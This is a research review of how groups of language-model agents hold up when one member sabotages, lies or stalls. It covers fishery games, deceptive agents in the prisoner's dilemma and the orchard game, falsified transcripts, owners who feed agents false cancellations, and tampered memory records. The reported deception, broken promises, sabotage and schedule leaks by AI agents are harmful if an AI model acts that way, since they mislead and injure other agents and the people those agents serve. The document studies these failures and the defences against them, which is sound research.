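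They also suggest redesigning tasks to need fewer robots. In the four-robot game, needing two robots at the lever instead of three was enough to withstand one saboteur, and the robots didn't have to identify it or predict what it would do. The drawback is that one robot is unnecessary when all four are honest. A second saboteur would also leave too few robots to open the door and go through it.

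## Groups of language-model agents with a malicious member

A group is resilient if it keeps most of its cooperative performance when a member turns malicious:

resilience = performance with the malicious member / performance without it

A group that sustains a fishery for 12 rounds without a saboteur but only 6 with one has a resilience of 50%. Performance should exclude the malicious member's earnings, as social welfare does. It should also be measured relative to what the group would get if nobody cooperated. For example, if mutual defection gives each member 1 and the group's average payoff falls from 3 to 2, the group has kept half of its gain from cooperating, even though it has kept two thirds of its raw payoff.

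Most experiments with language models measure how much agents cooperate when none of them is malicious. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) points out that when all members of a group are copies of one model, an agent that responds to its circumstances can behave the same way as one that follows a fixed rule. For example, if everyone contributes, an agent that always contributes looks the same as one that would stop as soon as another agent did, until a member defects.

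### One uncooperative agent in four

Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues (2025), in *The Subtle Art of Defection*, tested groups of four agents that shared a resource such as a fishery. The agents talked and then decided how much to take in each of up to 12 rounds, and the game ended early if they exhausted the resource. The researchers had one agent grab more than its share, make false promises, threaten the others, punish them, move first to dictate terms, or hoard for fear that others would. A language model drafted several plans for this agent before each game, and the system picked the most promising one and revised it after every round.

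| Model | Rounds survived if all cooperate | Rounds survived with one uncooperative agent | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 12.0 | 6.0 | 50% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12.0 | 5.2 | 43% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 10.0 | 3.5 | 35% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 8.0 | 2.0 | 25% |
| Mistral Large | 6.7 | 4.6 | 69% |
| Mistral-7B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |

Mistral-7B has perfect resilience on this measure because its groups ruined the resource in the first round even when everyone was supposed to cooperate. Resilience is therefore informative only alongside the level of cooperation. Groups of the two GPT models cooperated perfectly without a malicious member, but adding one cut their survival time by at least half.

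Most of the six behaviours are selfish rather than malicious. The exception is punishment, which the researchers define as harming others even at a cost to oneself. Punishment did the least damage because the agent punished others only when they overused the resource. Greed and moving first emptied the fishery almost at once. An agent that wanted the fish gone would also take as many as it could, so the result for greed is a fair guide to the effect malice would have in this fishery.

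### Five defectors among 104

In *When Extremists Enter LLM Societies*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) ran five rounds of the prisoner's dilemma among 104 agents, five of which had instructions to defect every time. Cooperation fell from 95.4% to 83.0% with GPT-5.5 and from 77.9% to 65.4% with GLM-4.7.

Part of this fall occurs because five agents that never cooperate lower the average by themselves. The other 99 agents cooperated in about 87% of their moves with GPT-5.5 and 69% with GLM-4.7, so they kept about 91% and 88% of their cooperation, respectively. Their reaction to the defectors accounts for roughly two thirds of the total fall.

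DeepSeek-V4-Flash did worse, with an average payoff of 1.54, more than 30% below what it earned without defectors. Mutual defection pays 1 in this game, so the group kept less than 45% of its gain from cooperating.

Group size may matter as well as the share of bad members. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, had three small models write strategies as code, with instructions to serve either the group or themselves. They mixed these strategies in groups of 4 to 256. In a game where half the members must contribute to avert a disaster, groups with a selfish majority did worse the larger they were.

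In the public goods game, welfare collapsed for Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini when only about 40% of the strategies were group-minded. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite did well even when all its strategies were supposedly selfish, because they often cooperated until the last round. Gemini's result is little evidence of how a group would fare with malicious members, which would have no reason to cooperate so often.

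### How messages help a deceiver

Agents in most of these games can talk, and it isn't obvious whether talking helps the group or the attacker more. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) compared 30-round games with and without messages. The agents were copies of Gemma-3-12B, a small open model, with neutral, benevolent or deceptive instructions.

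In the two-player prisoner's dilemma, the researchers reversed 10% of moves at random, so a defection could be an accident. Honest agents could use messages to explain such accidents. With messages, neutral agents returned to cooperation after 22% of mutual defections, compared with 9% without them. Deceptive agents broke 84% of their promises to cooperate, and their partners stopped cooperating with them. When the researchers simulated a population in which the more successful types spread, the deceptive agents died out if agents could send messages.

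By contrast, messages helped a lone deceiver and hurt its three benevolent companions in a four-player game about a polluted orchard. Each agent either harvests apples or cleans up waste, and at least two must clean in each round to keep pace with the pollution. With messages, the deceiver earned 7.13 per round and its companions earned 1.38 each. Without messages, the deceiver earned 3.76 and its companions 2.14 each. The deceiver had pledged to clean in 43% of the rounds in which it harvested.

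The three benevolent agents each earned 2.39 when the fourth member was neutral, and 58% of that when it was a deceiver. The group's total earnings were higher with the deceiver (11.27, compared with 8.67), but only because the total includes the deceiver's own earnings.

An agent in the prisoner's dilemma can stop cooperating with just one partner, but an agent that stops cleaning the orchard also loses apples itself and hurts the other honest members. The deceiver was selfish rather than malicious, since it had instructions to mislead others for its own benefit, but a malicious agent could exploit the same weakness.

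A program that read the deceivers' written reasoning in the prisoner's dilemma couldn't distinguish sincere promises to cooperate from false ones. Another program that read the model's internal activity separated them perfectly. But only 25 of the 1,261 promises were sincere, and the model lied because of an instruction, so the result is encouraging but doesn't yet amount to a working lie detector.

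### When the transcript is false

False messages can also damage a group in which everyone wants to cooperate. In *Be Careful Who You Trust* (Liu, Dalton and colleagues, 2026), groups of identical models played a stag hunt, choosing one after another. Hunting the stag yields a payoff of 4 if enough agents join in and 0 otherwise, while hunting a hare always yields 2. The researchers secretly reversed some agents' choices, both in the transcript that the others read and in the move that counted, and had the model write a plausible reason for each reversed choice.

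In groups of five, at least three agents had to hunt the stag for the group to succeed. The group succeeded in 97% of rounds when one agent was corrupted and 12% when four were. Again, much of this drop follows directly from the researchers reversing the corrupted agents' choices. If all five choose the stag and the researchers reverse four choices, only one hunter is left. Judged by the agents' original choices, the group would still have succeeded in 78% of rounds.

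The honest agents' willingness to cooperate therefore fell much less than the results did. In one analysis, they earned an average of 1.44 per turn at the highest level of corruption, less than the 2 they could have guaranteed by hunting hares. They had been instructed to help the group reach the best outcome, which may be why they kept cooperating.

The corrupted agents had the same goal as the others, so their corruption resembles a fault more than an attack. The experiment also did not include matching five-agent games without corruption, which are needed to measure resilience properly.

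### Broken promises without a villain

In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put GPT-5.2, Llama-4-Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6 in groups of five for ten rounds of six games. They gave no agent a hostile role. In each round, an agent wrote a private plan, announced a move to the group and then chose its actual move. Claude departed from its announced move 0% of the time in one game and 62% in another, while Llama did so between 10% and 99% of the time. Where agents did so most often, they had planned over 90% of these departures in advance.

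One of the games is the diner's dilemma, in which five diners split a bill equally and each gains by ordering an expensive meal. Everyone earns 3 if all order cheap meals, but only 2 if all order expensive ones. One Llama agent playing with four GPT agents earned 0.82 per round, while the GPT agents earned 2.37 each. With four Claude agents, it earned 0.02 and the Claude agents earned 2.62 each. The Llama agent seems to have believed the others when they announced that they would order cheap meals. Its losses lasted all ten rounds, although none of the other agents was trying to hurt it.

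Broken promises are also a poor sign of harm. In a group of five Llama agents, all of them announced expensive meals in almost every round but then ordered cheap ones, so each earned 2.99. In a group of one Claude agent and four GPT agents, all five began by falsely promising to order cheap meals, but within a few rounds they were honestly announcing expensive ones. Their trust in one another rose from about 1.3 to 4.0 on a five-point scale, but they were no more cooperative than before and their payoffs stayed at 2. A trust score based on kept promises would therefore not distinguish honesty from cooperation.

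### Honest agents with malicious owners

An agent that never lies can still spread a lie that its owner gives it. In *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness*, Chugh, Singh and colleagues (2026) studied agents that schedule meetings for a professor and several students, each with access to its owner's calendar. In one setup, all the agents ran on GPT-5.4. In the other, one agent, usually the professor's, ran on Claude Opus 4.8.

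Scheduling was difficult even when all the agents were honest, but it usually worked for small groups. When the professor's agent had to arrange a meeting with three teaching assistants in a group chat, it succeeded in nine out of ten runs in both the GPT-5.4 setup and the mixed one. The researchers then had one assistant's agent keep making excuses for why its owner couldn't attend. Success fell to 0% in the GPT-5.4 setup and 30% in the mixed one. Nobody had told the agents how many assistants needed to attend or who could postpone the meeting, and the stalling agent exploited this.

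In another test, the researchers wanted one agent to persuade another to give up an existing appointment. The models refused direct requests to lie, so the researchers had a malicious owner tell its own agent, as fact, that the other party's appointment had been cancelled. The agent passed this on. In the GPT-5.4 setup, the deception succeeded in every run, whether the professor's side deceived the student's or the reverse. In the mixed setup, it succeeded in 30% of runs in one direction and 20% in the other, but the researchers had refined the attack only on GPT-5.4. Some victims acted on the claim even though they had recognised it was unverified.

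Testing the agent for honesty would not have helped, because it believed what its owner told it. A program that looked for deceptive intent in the agent's internal activity, as in the Gemma experiment, should find none. If one owner in ten supplies a false claim and every agent accurately relays its owner's claim, a tenth of the claims will be false even though every agent passes the honesty test. An agent's reputation for honesty could even make things worse by making a dishonest owner's claims more credible.

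The recipient has to check the claim itself, for example by asking whoever arranged the appointment. A record of false claims should also follow the owner, who could otherwise just switch to a new agent. Chugh and colleagues propose a "social harness", software that manages an agent's dealings with outsiders. It has five layers:

- signed identities that tie each agent to a known owner
- reliable messages that reach everyone in the same order
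- a personal filter that checks whether a sender has the authority to make a claim
- rules for each task, such as how many people a meeting needs
- institutions that can examine tamper-evident records and revoke an identity

The filter could stop a false cancellation from someone who had no part in the appointment, but it couldn't expose a lie about the owner's own calendar, because nobody else can see it. A rule about attendance would help in that case by letting the meeting go ahead without the liar. Chugh and colleagues have not yet tested the harness.

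Some attacks involve no falsehood. Several students' agents each asked the professor's agent about a different weekday, and in every run it revealed when the professor was available and named the appointments. Each request looked harmless, but someone who collected the answers could learn the professor's movements for the whole week.

### Which remedies work without self-interest

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared four kinds of remedy for defection in the prisoner's dilemma, a public goods game, the Traveler's Dilemma and a trust game. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, and told each agent to maximise its own points. On a scale where 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates, the agents averaged 0.07 without any remedy. Every model except GPT-4o, the oldest, defected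 nearly all the time.

With repetition, agents keep the same partners, while with reputation they meet new partners each round and see those partners' records. With mediation, an agent can let a mediator choose for it by rules everyone knows. With contracts, the agents agree in advance on payments that depend on their moves. The agents themselves proposed the mediators and contracts and voted on them.

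The last column of the table is not something CoopEval tested. It follows from the rules of each remedy.

| Remedy | Average score | What is left if one participant doesn't care about reward |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 0.59 | The others can stop cooperating after the first betrayal |
| Reputation | 0.32 | The others can avoid a known defector until it changes its identity |
| Mediation | 0.70 | The mediator can defect on behalf of those who use it |
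| Contracts | 0.80 | The others receive compensation, if the participant has signed and can pay |

When Tewolde and colleagues also simulated users who switch to whichever models earn the most, scores rose to about 1 under repetition, mediation and contracts. They prove that these remedies can sustain cooperation among self-interested agents. The remedies can only limit the harm from a malicious agent.

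The four-player game with a multiplier of 1.6 shows a limit on the protection that mediation and contracts can give, because the rule that best deters selfish players also gives a malicious player the most power. Suppose a mediator contributes for its users only if all four players use it. A selfish player will join, because that earns 1.6 instead of 1. A malicious player can refuse, which leaves everyone with 1 and no gain from cooperating. If the mediator contributes even when only three players use it, those three get 1.2 each. But then a selfish player would refuse too, since withholding earns 2.2 instead of 1.6.

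A contract avoids this conflict. Suppose anyone who withholds must pay 0.4 to each of the other three players. A withholder then ends with 1 and each of the others with 1.6, the same as under full cooperation. As long as somebody can enforce the payment, the others lose nothing, whatever the withholder's motive. A malicious player may refuse to sign, but the others will know this before they contribute. The contract protects them only against the harms it lists.

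Reputation was the weakest remedy, partly because the models cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no record. An agent would then do better to discard a good reputation, which would help an attacker who can easily create new identities. Giving agents more detail, including the records of a partner's earlier partners, lowered the score from 0.32 to 0.23. Tewolde and colleagues ran each combination of models only three times, so these averages are more reliable than the results for any one pairing.

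### Remembering too much

Repetition and reputation both require memory, but more memory can make agents less cooperative. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had seven open models play four social dilemmas for up to 500 rounds and showed them between 0 and 80 past rounds. Cooperation declined with longer histories in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92% of the time when shown two past rounds and 21% when shown 80. In the other ten combinations, cooperation stayed at 95% or higher.

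The content of the history seems to matter more than its length. When the researchers replaced 78 of the 80 visible rounds with invented records of mutual cooperation, all five models became much more cooperative. Agents with long memories cooperated less than short-memory partners in the same game, by 28 percentage points for Llama-4-Scout. Having the models reason in writing before each move usually made the decline in cooperation worse, perhaps because they used the reasoning to list old defections.

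A long memory can prolong a conflict. Suppose an agent retaliates whenever it remembers a defection, and its partner defects by accident in 10% of rounds. The agent will retaliate 19% of the time if it remembers the last two rounds, and almost always if it remembers the last 80.

But a short memory also helps an attacker. Suppose an agent cooperates whenever its partner's last two moves were cooperative. A malicious partner can repeatedly cooperate twice and then defect, and the agent will cooperate every time the partner defects. The agent can distinguish this attacker from an honest partner that makes mistakes only by keeping a long record; over 80 rounds, the attacker defects about 27 times and the honest partner about eight.

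A system could store the full record outside the model, calculate a trust score from it, and show the model only the score and the last few moves. The agent could then forgive an accident and still notice a pattern. Liu and colleagues suggest summaries and selective forgetting as topics for future work. The invented records in their experiment also suggest that anyone who can write to an agent's memory can restore its trust without behaving any better, so the record needs protection from tampering.

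The researchers also trained Mistral-7B on examples of reasoning about long-term benefits. With 80 rounds of history, its cooperation rose to about 100% in three games and 96% in the fourth. The training may not improve resilience, because an agent that has learned to cooperate regardless of the history could be easy to exploit. Games between well-meaning copies don't test for that.

### Scripted villains and ageing models

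Nearly all the hostile agents in these experiments were instructed to behave badly. An agent with a malicious objective of its own might choose a better time to act. The five defectors in the large prisoner's dilemma defected from the first round, which exposed them. Agents instructed to be malicious can also be too reluctant. In one of the tests by Chugh and colleagues, a student tried to lure someone to a gathering by having a mutual acquaintance send the invitation, but the student's own agent often refused to make the request.

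A group's measured resilience depends on how well the researchers script the attack, so a better attack may lower it. Kulshreshtha and colleagues combined survival, earnings, equality and overuse into a single score for a group's health. With GPT-4.1-mini in the fishery, an uncooperative agent with one unchecked plan left the group with 51% of its normal score. Choosing the top-ranked of several plans lowered this to 27%, and discarding invalid plans lowered it to 23%.

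Some experiments also lack a necessary control group. Chen and colleagues tested how far agents with fixed extreme views shift the opinions of a group of 104. In a simulated financial crisis, opinions shifted by 2.80 points on a seven-point scale with one such agent and by 2.83 with ten. In an election scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.6 shifted by only 0.90 points, while three other models shifted by 2.8 to 2.9. But the researchers measured these shifts against a survey taken before any discussion, and did not run the discussion without extremists. Discussing a crisis may lead agents to express more alarm even when no extremists are present, which would explain why ten extremists seemed to have about the same effect as one.

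Small samples add to the uncertainty. If the scheduling agents' true success rate is 30%, a set of ten runs will show a rate of either 10% or lower or 50% or higher about 30% of the time. The fall from 90% to 0% is too large to be chance, but the difference between 20% and 30% could easily be.

None of these experiments repeats another with only the models changed. The orchard game of November 2026 comes closest to replicating the fishery result, since it also has one bad member in a group of four and the others suffer, but it used Gemma-3-12B, a small model from 2025. GPT-5.5 lost much less in the prisoner's dilemma, but fewer than 5% of the agents there were hostile, compared with a quarter in the fishery, so the better result may have nothing to do with the newer model. The most recent models tested, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, were no longer the strongest available by December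 2026.
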